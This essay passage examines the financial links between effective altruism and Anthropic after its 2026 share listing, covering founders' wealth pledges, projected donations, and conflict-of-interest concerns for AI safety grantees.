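Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 made the financial connection much bigger. Netflix released *The Altruists*, its series about FTX, the same day. In her Fortune article *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) wrote that both events presented effective altruism as a bold Silicon Valley invention. She pointed out that development economists had tested which aid programmes work years before the movement existed, and that three of them won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. She also argued that promising to give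 away billions doesn't excuse reckless behaviour, and noted that Anthropic had warned investors in its own prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Her history is correct, though the movement began in Oxford and GiveWell can use randomised trials well without having invented them. Her complaint about wealth is harder to dismiss, because a company that expects its product to be dangerous has a very convenient reason to keep building it if the founders will give away most of what they earn.

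Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Fortune's page of coverage on him, *Dario Amodei*, put the seven founders' combined stake at $200 billion before the company's listing, and 80% of that is $160 billion. Torres (2026), a fierce critic of effective altruism, predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that billions would flow into the movement. Nobody knows how much will, but if a tenth of the $160 billion went to the movement's causes over 20 years, they would get $800 million a year. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* counted $1.25 billion from six grantmakers close to effective altruism in 2025, so the new money would increase that by almost two-thirds.

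A forum writer described a possible loop in which effective altruism directed people to AI safety, some of them joined AI companies and became rich, and their donations now support the organisations that are supposed to check those companies. This can cause problems without anyone acting dishonestly. A researcher hoping for a grant might soften a criticism of Anthropic or look harder for faults at OpenAI, even if the donor would never have punished the criticism.

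A commenter on burner2's post had raised this conflict of interest in March 2025. Another user guessed that month that people sympathetic to the movement held Anthropic shares worth between $5 billion and $30 billion or more. The commenter thought a policymaker who learned about the shares could reasonably expect effective altruists to prove that their proposals weren't designed to help Anthropic. That would be very hard to prove in such a technical field, and Anthropic's competitors would have an incentive to keep raising the question.

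The commenter suggested a firewall between donors who own Anthropic shares and the people who choose which groups to fund. This would give researchers more freedom to criticise the company, but their budgets would still depend on its share price. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, these donors would have much less to give, including to AI safety groups that had never called themselves effective altruists.
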